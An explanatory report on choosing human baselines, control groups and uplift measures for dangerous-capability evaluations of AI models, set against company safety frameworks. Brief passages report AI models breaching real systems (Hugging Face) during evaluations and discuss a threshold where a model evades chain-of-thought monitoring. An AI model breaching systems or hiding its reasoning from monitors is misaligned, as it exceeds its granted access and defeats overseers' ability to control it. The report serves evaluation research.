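# Choosing human baselines for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

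## What a baseline is, and why a score needs one

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The fields of concern are fairly settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a typical evaluation, in which researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. If a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may add safeguards, such as making it decline certain requests from the general public.

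Developers run these tests in-house and publish the results in model reports or system cards. Outsiders run them too. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. External evaluators often work under tight limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access may be widening. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level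 access its chief executive had pledged.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of biology questions. If each question has four options and only one is right, blind guessing would earn 25%, so the model does somewhat better than chance. If practising specialists average 30% on the same questions, the model has outperformed them. If first-year students average 80%, the score gives little cause for concern. The meaning of the 40% depends on what it is compared with. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, where they explain that nobody can tell what a score of 60% means for real-world risk from the figure on its own.

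A baseline is the reference point against which someone reads a result, and a score is not informative without one. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues think the score of human experts will often be the most informative baseline, partly because human ability changes less from year to year than the score of the best current model. Where no human comparison is feasible, they accept a more capable model as the reference point, or a panel of specialists who say what score would worry them. A baseline is of little use if the report doesn't describe it, and they warn about claims that a model beats the human average when the report does not make clear which humans.

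### Two questions about the same model

A model-alone test checks whether a model can do what a skilled person does. The model does the task by itself, and evaluators compare its score with human scores. Most benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, work this way.

To find out whether a model lets a person do something they could not do before, researchers need an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not. This tests the person and the model together.

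A model's performance when working alone does not reliably show how much it would help a person. The model may know the answer while its user does not know what to ask, cannot pick the good reply out of several plausible ones, or lacks the manual skill to carry it out. But a model that fails when given one try at a question may still greatly help someone who questions it for hours and checks its answers against other sources. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift study for this reason, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. The gap can be wider for physical work. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to AI did not raise the rate at which novices completed the main sequence of tasks, though few in either group completed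 it.

Official language does not clearly separate the two questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many capability thresholds are loosely worded in terms of increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work, without specifying whether the human in the comparison has AI help.

The result of an uplift study also depends on how participants are assigned to its two groups. If they choose for themselves, those who pick the AI may be the ones who already program or who care more about doing well, and their higher scores would then be partly due to those traits. In random assignment, chance decides who goes where, each participant has a known probability of landing in either group, and nobody can predict the result. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on medicine's checklist for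 reporting trials, this balances the groups on traits that affect the outcome, including traits nobody thought to measure, and lets researchers calculate how likely chance alone is to produce the gap they see. Alternating by a fixed rule is not random assignment, so the study by Zhang and colleagues is only partly a randomised trial, because ten of its novices alternated between having the AI and not having it.

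The balance holds only on average, so the groups in a small trial can still differ by chance. The CONSORT commentary suggests that trials with fewer than about 200 participants may need extra measures to keep their groups alike. Many studies in this field are that small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants.

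In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend addressing both questions in one experiment with at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition helps detect when people are only passing on the model's output, which may be the case if assisted people and the AI alone score the same.

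### Control condition and baseline

Paskov and colleagues distinguish between "baseline" and "control", terms that researchers in this field often use interchangeably. A control condition is the comparison group within one study that lets researchers say what the AI caused. Researchers describe it by stating what the group may use, for example the internet without AI. A baseline, in their usage, is a reference point for interpreting and comparing amounts of uplift across studies or over time.

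Suppose a trial finds that novices with a model succeed more often than novices with only a search engine. The search-engine group is the control condition, and comparing the two groups shows whether the model made a difference to these people on this task. To judge whether that difference is large, a reader needs a baseline from outside the comparison, such as the success rate of trained professionals or the uplift that last year's model gave in a similar trial. A control group must be randomly assigned and work alongside the treated group. A baseline doesn't have to meet those requirements, so experts who took the same test a year ago can serve as one, but the difference between their score and the novices' does not measure the effect of AI.

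Both reference points drift. The control condition changes as what an ordinary person has at hand "without AI" changes. The baseline shifts more slowly, which one of the interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem because the reference point creeps upward and each new comparison looks unremarkable. In a made-up example, novices with the internet succeed 10% of the time, and four successive models each raise that rate by another 5 percentage points. Comparing each model only with the previous release shows four small steps and hides the overall rise from 10% to 30%. McCaslin and colleagues worry about the same problem in model-alone tests that use other models as the only point of comparison. An easy remedy is to keep one old, fixed baseline in the report beside the current one.

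### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is the change in what a person achieves when given the AI. The word has no agreed technical meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that the UK institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, that a RAND paper applies it to any gain in human performance, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human involved. The word suggests a gain, but Paskov and colleagues note that some "uplift studies" find no gain in human performance. In this report, uplift can be positive, zero or negative.

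Write $p_0$ for the success rate in the control condition and $p_1$ for the success rate with the AI. There are two ways to compare them:

$$\text{uplift as a difference} = p_1 - p_0$$

$$\text{uplift as a ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The difference is in percentage points, and the ratio is a multiple. An AI that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% triples it, and so does one that raises it from 30% to 90%. But if a thousand people try, the first AI produces 20 extra successes and the second produces 600. A reader who hears only "three times more likely" cannot tell these cases apart.

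The difference from the baseline also misleads. Rises from 1% to 16% and from 60% to 75% are both gains of 15 points, but a defender who planned for the old rate faces sixteen times as many successful attacks in the first case and only a quarter more in the second. Risk modellers like ratios for this reason. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability. If the number of attempts stays the same, expected successes grow by that ratio.

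Vaccaro and colleagues go further and propose the ratio as the primary measure of harmful uplift, because it is easy to grasp and has no units, so a doubling means the same thing whether the underlying measure is accuracy, speed or a quality score. But this does not hold for scales with an arbitrary zero. On a quality scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling. If the same scale is renumbered from 0 to 4, that rise becomes 1 to 3, a tripling. Success rates have a real zero and avoid this problem, but because $p_1$ cannot exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed $1/p_0$. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. If more than 20% of the control group already succeeds, no AI can reach that ratio.

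The ratio breaks down at the other end, when nobody in the control condition succeeds, because $p_0$ is zero and the division is undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and read it as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is sensible as an alarm, but it needs care as a measurement, because seeing no successes among 20 people doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If about one person in seven succeeds at a task, all 20 people will still fail about one time in twenty.

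Medical trials face the same problem. Relative measures tend to be more stable between populations with different starting risks, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, but on their own they invite overstatement when the outcome is rare, as severe misuse hopefully is. CONSORT (2025) therefore asks trial authors to report both an absolute and a relative effect for any yes-or-no outcome. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so. A simpler option, which *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* regards as arguably enough, is to report the rate in each group along with either measure. Readers can then calculate the other measure from the two rates, $p_0$ and $p_1$.

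### One task, four numbers

In an invented example, evaluators set one task and score every attempt by the same rule. The success rate is 10% for novices with the internet, 25% for novices who also have the model, 60% for experts, and 70% for the model working alone.

| Comparison | Figures | Headline it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone against experts | 70% and 60% | "AI outperforms experts" |
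| Assisted novices against experts | 25% and 60% | "AI does not turn novices into experts" |
| Assisted against unassisted novices, as a ratio | 25% and 10% | "AI makes novices 2.5 times as likely to succeed" |
| Assisted against unassisted novices, as a difference | 25% and 10% | "AI helps 15 more novices in every hundred" |
| Assisted novices against model alone | 25% and 70% | "People get in the way of the AI" |

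All five headlines are true, but they bear on different dangers. If the worry is a system that carries out the harmful work by itself, the relevant comparison is the model's 70% against the experts' 60%. If the worry is an untrained person doing the work with the model's advice, the relevant figure is the uplift of 15 points, or 2.5 times, whether or not the model beats the experts. The choice between them depends on the threat model, the stated account of who would cause the harm and how.

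The 10% is the most dangerous number to leave out, because a reader who doesn't see it may credit the model with the whole 25%, when two in five of those successes would have happened anyway. The 70% is evidence that the novices are leaving much of the model's ability unused. The 25% therefore applies to these users with their present habits, and more practised users might do much better with the same model. Zhang and colleagues compared the same four groups in a real study and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it.

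The certainty of the 15-point difference depends on the size of the groups. With 40 novices in each group, 4 succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the trial has not ruled out that the model made no difference. With 400 in each group, the same percentages give an interval of roughly 10 to 20 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for claims of this kind. Filled in with the invented result for the larger groups, it would read: among novices attempting this task, access to the model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 20), from 10% to 25%, compared with the internet alone, over the period of the study; any claim about other people, tasks or models needs further evidence.

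## How the threat model decides the comparison

Besides naming who would cause the harm, a threat model sets out the steps, the resources available and what the AI contributes. Evaluators can get from such an account to a baseline by asking four questions:

1. Who acts? The answer determines whom to recruit for the comparison group, or whose scores to use.
2. Which step stops them now? This determines the task.
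3. What help do they already have? This determines what the comparison group may use.
4. Does the AI advise a person or act alone? An AI that advises calls for an uplift study, and an AI that acts alone calls for a model-alone test.

The question about the obstacle is probably the easiest to get wrong. A harmful project usually takes several steps, and if the chance of passing each step doesn't depend on the others, the chance of finishing is their product:

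$$P(\text{success}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$$

Suppose a project has three steps, which people pass 90%, 5% and 80% of the time, so they finish the project 3.6% of the time. An AI that makes the first step certain raises this to 4%, while one that doubles the pass rate on the middle step, from 5% to 10%, raises it to 7.2%. Evaluators who tested only the first step could record a perfect score and still learn almost nothing about the danger.

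In biology, people disagree about which step is the obstacle. A common answer is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down or teach. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a protocol in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions or diagnose a failure that no document covers can take years. If the obstacle in a threat model is something people learn in a few weeks, the comparison group needs a few weeks to practise. Otherwise, researchers will credit the AI with gains that practice alone would have produced.

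The obstacle may also lie outside the laboratory. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood. Most evaluations test help with design and production, so they show little about how much a model would help an attacker who could already manage both.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's capability thresholds, accounts for existing help. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not already cause it, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021). At any given date, "without AI" describes different conditions for different people. A novice has a search engine and instructional videos, while a specialist also has colleagues, a laboratory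 and professional software.

The last question can have two answers for one threshold. OpenAI's highest biological level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or one that, once connected to equipment, completes the whole production process with no human involvement. Evaluators would need an expert uplift study to test for the first capability and a model-alone test for the second. A model that does poorly on one test could still reach the threshold through the other capability.

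### Five threat models and their baselines

The table applies the questions to five cases. The obstacles it lists are assumptions about a typical version of each threat, and an evaluator with better information should replace them.

| Threat model | Who acts | What stops them now | Help already at hand | Role of the AI | Matching baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice, known biological agent | One person without hands-on experience | Practical skill, and telling good advice from bad | Internet, textbooks, videos | Advises | Success rate of similar novices with the same help and no AI |
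| Expert team, novel biological agent | Trained specialists with a laboratory | Unsolved scientific problems, or a missing specialism | Colleagues, literature, professional software | Advises, or replaces a specialist | Similar teams without the AI, and teams that have the missing specialist |
| Moderately skilled cybercriminal | One person or a small group | The time and skill that each attack takes | Ready-made tools and paid services | Advises, or does part of the work | Successful attacks per month by similar people with ordinary tools |
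| AI agent acting alone | The model | Its own ability, and the defences it meets | The tools and access it has been given | Acts alone | Professionals' results on the same complete task, beside a fixed pass mark |
| AI doing AI research | A developer's researchers and the model | Researchers' time | Staff, computing power, earlier models | Advises, and increasingly acts alone | The pace of research at a fixed past date, and research engineers on the same tasks |

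When the threat model is a lone novice, expert scores are the wrong main comparison. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. That result did not show whether a beginner could do anything new with the model's help. The research group Active Site addressed that question with a laboratory trial of novices. In a post for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, an Active Site researcher stresses that the trial directly tested only this threat model.

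An expert team needs a different and much harder study. The METR post gives three reasons: expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work that could be used for both good and harm needs closer oversight. A marker can check whether each stage of an established protocol worked, but may have no correct answer to check a novel design against. The post recommends that researchers start piloting such studies now, before the results become urgent.

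In the cybercrime case, a success rate alone can miss the whole effect. For example, a criminal who attacks 10 targets a month and succeeds 2% of the time averages 0.2 successes a month. If an AI takes over the routine work and lets the same person attack 500 targets a month, still with a 2% success rate, the average rises fiftyfold to 10 successes a month, with no uplift in the success rate. The baseline therefore has to include volume or cost, for example successes per month or per thousand dollars spent.

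An AI agent acting alone has no user to uplift. Human results still help because they show how hard the task is, and a fixed pass mark shows whether the agent can complete it at all. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports real cases: an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. But parity with professionals is too high a threshold for raising an alarm, because an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts, where a professional succeeds in 50%, can still succeed many times if someone runs a thousand copies of it.

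Some dangerous abilities of an agent also have no human equivalent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers of loss-of-control risk, in which the model's work falls short of an expert's, roughly equals it, or surpasses the best experts'. The middle tier also requires the model to be able to evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. People produce no such record, so a human score can't serve as the baseline for this ability. A better reference point is how often the monitor catches a model that is known to be hiding something.

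For AI research, the natural measure is speed. OpenAI's top self-improvement level includes a model that produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks. But a company that has doubled its staff and computing power since 2024 would move faster even without help from AI, so comparing today's pace with 2024's measures the combined effect of everything that changed in between. To isolate the model's contribution, the company would have to compare similar current projects done with and without it.

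### Whom the frameworks name

AI companies turn threat models into policy through capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company has to add safeguards or stop. The next table gives the wording used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The CB-1 wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's policy, and the CB-2 wording comes from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents.

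| Threshold | Actor | Stated comparison | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model alone | None | What the expert could do without the model |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | "Existing bottlenecks" | Whose bottlenecks, and what "reasonably hardened" means |
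| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model, with tools | None | How many systems are "many" |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | How good a "highly performant" assistant is |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | None | How much help counts as "significantly" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A developer of novel weapons who lacks top specialists | World-leading specialists | How close a substitute the model must be |

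A study designed for OpenAI's biological High threshold may not fit Anthropic's CB-1, even though the two look alike. OpenAI's threshold is about creating a known threat, while CB-1 covers creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. CB-1 also includes groups, whose members can divide the work, whereas most uplift studies test people one at a time.

Both companies' "basic" person has some technical education or experience. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical background. A trial that recruits people with no laboratory experience may therefore underestimate how well these people would do, both with and without the AI. It could underestimate or overestimate the uplift, because people with some background may ask better questions and gain more, or they may already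 know much of what the model would tell them.

The words for the size of the effect are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance", "counterfactual" requires a comparison with what the person would have achieved otherwise, but there is no figure for how much assistance is "meaningful". "Significantly", in CB-1, is also ambiguous because statisticians call a difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. In a trial with 4,000 people in each group, a rise from 10% to 12% is statistically significant. The much larger gain in the earlier example was not, because each group had only 40 people. A company that read the word statistically could therefore cross its threshold, or avoid crossing it, by changing the size of the trial.

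Shorthand can loosen the wording further. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for a product that the company treated as High in biology as a precaution, shortens the threshold to whether the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This version omits the tools of 2021, so a reader who knew only the shorthand would have to guess what the novice could use without the model.

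OpenAI's cyber High level has the opposite problem, because it describes what the model can do but not who the attacker is. A model can reach it by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls this vague and objects that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates anything. The criminal with 500 targets could be such a case if a person still had to approve each attack. The second cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same wording but partly fills the gap by specifying "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", so an evaluator knows whom to recruit. However, "substantial" is left undefined, as "meaningful" was.

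Loose wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect the reviewers' judgement and measure what companies write rather than what they do, but evaluators have only the written text to use when choosing a baseline.

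### Changes to the wording during 2026

Thresholds can change faster than a long study can finish. Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February 24 and May 26, 2026. The last of these, version 3.3, was still the latest listed in July, and it revised the CB-2 threshold, a change Anthropic calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas, the threshold used to cover assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires that the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

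The newer wording gives evaluators a different test. Suppose expert-backed teams succeed at a harmless stand-in task 10% of the time, teams with the model 30%, and teams with a world-leading specialist 60%. Under the older wording, a reasonable reader could say that the model crossed the threshold, because it tripled the teams' success rate. The same reader could say that it did not cross the newer one, because it adds less than half of what the specialist adds. The newer wording has the advantage of specifying the comparison group, but it also makes the threshold look harder to cross. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a justified change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether this kind of revision is a legitimate adaptation or a weakened commitment.

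OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. In August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, promises a framework that better reflects future models and the environments in which they operate.

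OpenAI does not appear to have published replacement thresholds by December. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing cyber Critical level to the company's Astra model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new procedures, such as safety cases, and stronger evidence requirements for alignment. However, the 2025 text requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "without human intervention", while the September announcement uses the phrase "without a person guiding each step". The newer phrase may just be plain English for a general audience, but read literally, it would also cover a model that occasionally needs human help, so evaluators would have to decide how many hints to allow.

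### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whether an evaluator who can run only one biological uplift study should test novices or experts, and the frameworks only partly settle the question.

The argument for testing experts is that they already have most of what an attack requires. They know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer, and may be missing only one skill or piece of equipment. If a model supplies the missing part, they can succeed, while a novice with the same model still faces every other obstacle. Experts should therefore benefit from a new model first, and a company that waits for novices to succeed may get its warning years late. Past attackers have also included trained people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people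 in the United States, to a senior biodefence researcher.

The argument for using novices as the baseline is that they are numerous, and AI could give those who already have a motive to attack the expertise they lack. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Few people want to carry one out, and those who do seldom have the expertise. The article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries about malicious but otherwise average people gaining that expertise, though he adds that experts might become able to cause even greater destruction.

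Jia and colleagues strengthen the case for novices by arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They cite the 131,500 biological and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. But if novices can learn these skills in weeks from existing resources, more of them would succeed without AI, and uplift studies could attribute less of the success of AI users to AI. The low completion rates in the Active Site trial suggest that the skills are harder to combine than to learn one by one, although the trial's tasks may not match the simplest path.

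Some invented numbers help to locate the disagreement. Let $N$ be the number of people in a group, $t$ the chance that one of them tries in a given year, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the AI. If the AI doesn't change how many people try, then

$$\text{extra successes per year} = N \times t \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose a country has 10 million untrained adults and 20,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group makes an attempt each year. Novices then make 10 attempts a year and experts make 0.02, or one every 50 years. Suppose also that the AI raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and experts' from 20% to 40%. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

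| Assumptions | Extra successes per year, novices | Extra successes per year, experts |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| Novices improve only from 0.1% to 0.11% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Experts are 50 times as likely to try | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| The AI doubles the number of novices who try | 0.19 | 0.004 |

Under the starting assumptions, novices add more than 20 times as much risk as experts, even though AI raises the experts' success rate by 20 percentage points and the novices' by less than one. There are 500 times as many novices, so the experts' gain would have to be more than 500 times as large as the novices' to add more risk. Even an AI that made every expert succeed would add only 0.016 successes a year, which novices would match with a gain of 0.16 percentage points.

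If the two groups are equally willing to try, then, the answer depends on whether novices gain a small fraction of a percentage point or nothing. Uplift studies usually recruit far too few people to settle that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.26% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 11,000 people in each arm of the trial. A trial of the usual size that finds no significant uplift among novices is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute.

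Willingness is the other assumption that can reverse the result, and uplift studies don't measure it, because the researchers ask everyone to try. Past attacks offer a rough check on willingness and $p_0$, but not on $p_1$. Without AI, the starting assumptions give 0.01 successes a year by novices and 0.004 by experts, so novices should account for about 70% of past successes. But trained people are prominent in the known cases, which suggests that at least one of those assumptions is wrong, though a handful of attacks is weak evidence. Perhaps experts are much more likely to try than one in a million, in which case they may also be the larger AI-related risk. Or perhaps unaided novices almost never succeed, in which case they account for few past attacks but could still account for most of the extra ones once they have AI help.

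An AI may also change who attempts an attack. Someone who now thinks an attack is hopeless might try one with a patient AI adviser, which is the situation in the table's last row. This effect could be larger for novices, because experts already know roughly what they could achieve.

The formula gives every success the same weight, which makes novices seem the larger concern. OpenAI associates its High biological level with known threats and its Critical level with novel ones that could kill millions. Under the starting assumptions, experts become the larger concern once their average success does more than about 23 times as much harm as a novice's. A novel agent could easily exceed that ratio, but an expert's chance of success with one would be far lower than the 20% and 40% used here, which better suit a known agent.

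The case for studying novices is stronger when the goal is to estimate how many extra attacks with known agents AI might cause, unless experts are far more likely to attempt one. Expert studies are more useful for early warning, provided that novices will also face the obstacles that AI helps experts overcome. If novices are held back by a lack of practical skill, a model could help experts for years without novices making similar gains.

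Comparing only novices and experts also leaves out the people in between. Suppose the same country has 200,000 biology graduates without specialist experience. They are as willing to try as everyone else, and their success rate rises from 2% to 10%. That increase adds 0.016 successes a year, four times as many as the experts add. These graduates have the kind of basic technical background that both OpenAI and Anthropic specify, so a company that wants to test its own threshold should probably recruit them first.

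The frameworks settle the dispute by assigning known agents to people with basic training and novel agents to experts or to the model itself. This leaves out substantial help for an expert who wants a known agent. The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts minor uplift to experts in its lowest biological tier, and its next two tiers cover novices with known threats and experts with novel ones. If experts are 50 times as likely to try, the omitted combination is the largest risk in the table.

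## What the comparison group may already use

Evaluators also have to decide what the comparison group may use. "Without AI" was once a clear instruction, but search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so people can get help from AI without looking for it. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen very different choices. Some studies allow only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provide different software or access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that any control group has some technology. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before AI coding assistants.

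The table shows six possible control conditions for one invented trial with novices. The treated group has the internet and the tested model, and 25% succeed.

| What the control group has besides the internet | Question | Control group's success | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | What does the model add to a world without AI? | 10% | 15 points |
| Ordinary AI search features | What does it add for people who already get AI answers when they search? | 14% | 11 points |
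| An earlier model from the same developer | What does the new release add to the old one? | 18% | 7 points |
| The best open-weight model | What does it add to AI that nobody can withdraw? | 21% | 4 points |
| Specialist software | Is it more useful than professionals' existing tools? | 12% | 13 points |
| Advice from a human expert | Can it replace a personal adviser? | 30% | −5 points |

All six results are correct. But a reader who sees only the 4-point difference may conclude that AI hardly helps novices, even though the model has raised their success to 2.5 times what it would be without AI.

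A control group that can use the internet but not AI most clearly shows AI's total effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from January 2024, used this kind of control group. Allowing AI search features is closer to how most people now work, but search companies change those features without notice, so two trials six months apart could have different control conditions under the same name.

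An earlier model is the natural comparison for a developer deciding whether a new release needs stronger safeguards than the last one. This comparison works only if the earlier model stays the same. One interviewee described a public model that began refusing many more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer access the older version.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it after release, and users can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. If the control group gets the official version, which still refuses these requests, the trial will underestimate what a determined attacker can already do and overstate what the new model adds.

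When the comparison group has specialist software, researchers also have to decide whether the other group gets the model instead of the software or in addition to it. The table treats the model and the software as alternatives. If both groups had the software, and 30% of the people who also had the model succeeded, the model would raise the success rate by 18 points from the 12% achieved with software alone, which is more than it adds to the internet alone. This comparison is usually more relevant to risk because an attacker can use both.

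Finding that a model helps no more than a human expert is not reassuring, because few would-be attackers have an expert willing to advise them, while almost anyone can use a public model. A model that comes within 5 points of a personal adviser could be very dangerous. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its middle biological tier similarly, giving the example of information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts".

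### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk, as the term is used here, is the risk compared with a world without AI. Marginal risk is the risk compared with what people can already use. If the open-weight model in the table is the strongest AI that attackers can already get, the two are related like this:

$$\underbrace{25 - 10}_{\text{absolute: 15 points}} = \underbrace{25 - 21}_{\text{marginal: 4 points}} + \underbrace{21 - 10}_{\text{already available: 11 points}}$$

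Some papers use these words differently. The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls risk "marginal" relative to any baseline, including one without AI. So does *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as 2023-level technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they mean, so a company that promises to assess marginal risk may be promising either of two very different comparisons.

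The argument for marginal risk is that a company controls only its own release. If the open-weight model gets novices to 21% whatever the company does, withholding the new model prevents a rise of 4 points but also prevents any benefits the model would bring. GovAI thinks marginal risk is often an appropriate measure because it shows how much a model increases risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

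The argument for absolute risk is that defenders face all of it, whichever model it came from. A health agency deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks needs to know about the 15 points. Marginal risk also depends on what rivals release. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, each of which raises novices' success from 10% to 21%, and no other AI comes close. Each company compares its model with the other's and finds no marginal risk. Both are right, since withdrawing one model would leave the rate at 21%, but withdrawing both would bring it back to 10%. GovAI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models.

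Marginal risk is a good guide to a release decision when existing models will stay available, as open-weight models will. A rival's closed model is a weaker baseline because the rival could later add safeguards or withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses both ideas. Its biological High threshold is close to absolute, because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, a condition intended to avoid a race to the bottom. That condition would work better if rivals adopted it too, because safeguards stronger than a reckless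 competitor's can still be inadequate.

### Fixing the comparison to a year

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that defines "existing" resources as those available at a fixed date. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 keeps the 2021 comparison in its middle biological tier. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the 2021 baseline excludes it and everything that followed. A 2023 baseline would include some capable chatbots.

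Limiting the comparison group to tools available in a fixed year keeps the threshold from rising as AI improves. If "existing tools" meant whatever was available on the day of the test, each generation of models would raise the baseline for the next. A model that made novices very dangerous might never cross the threshold if last year's model was nearly as good. A fixed year also makes results from different years easier to compare.

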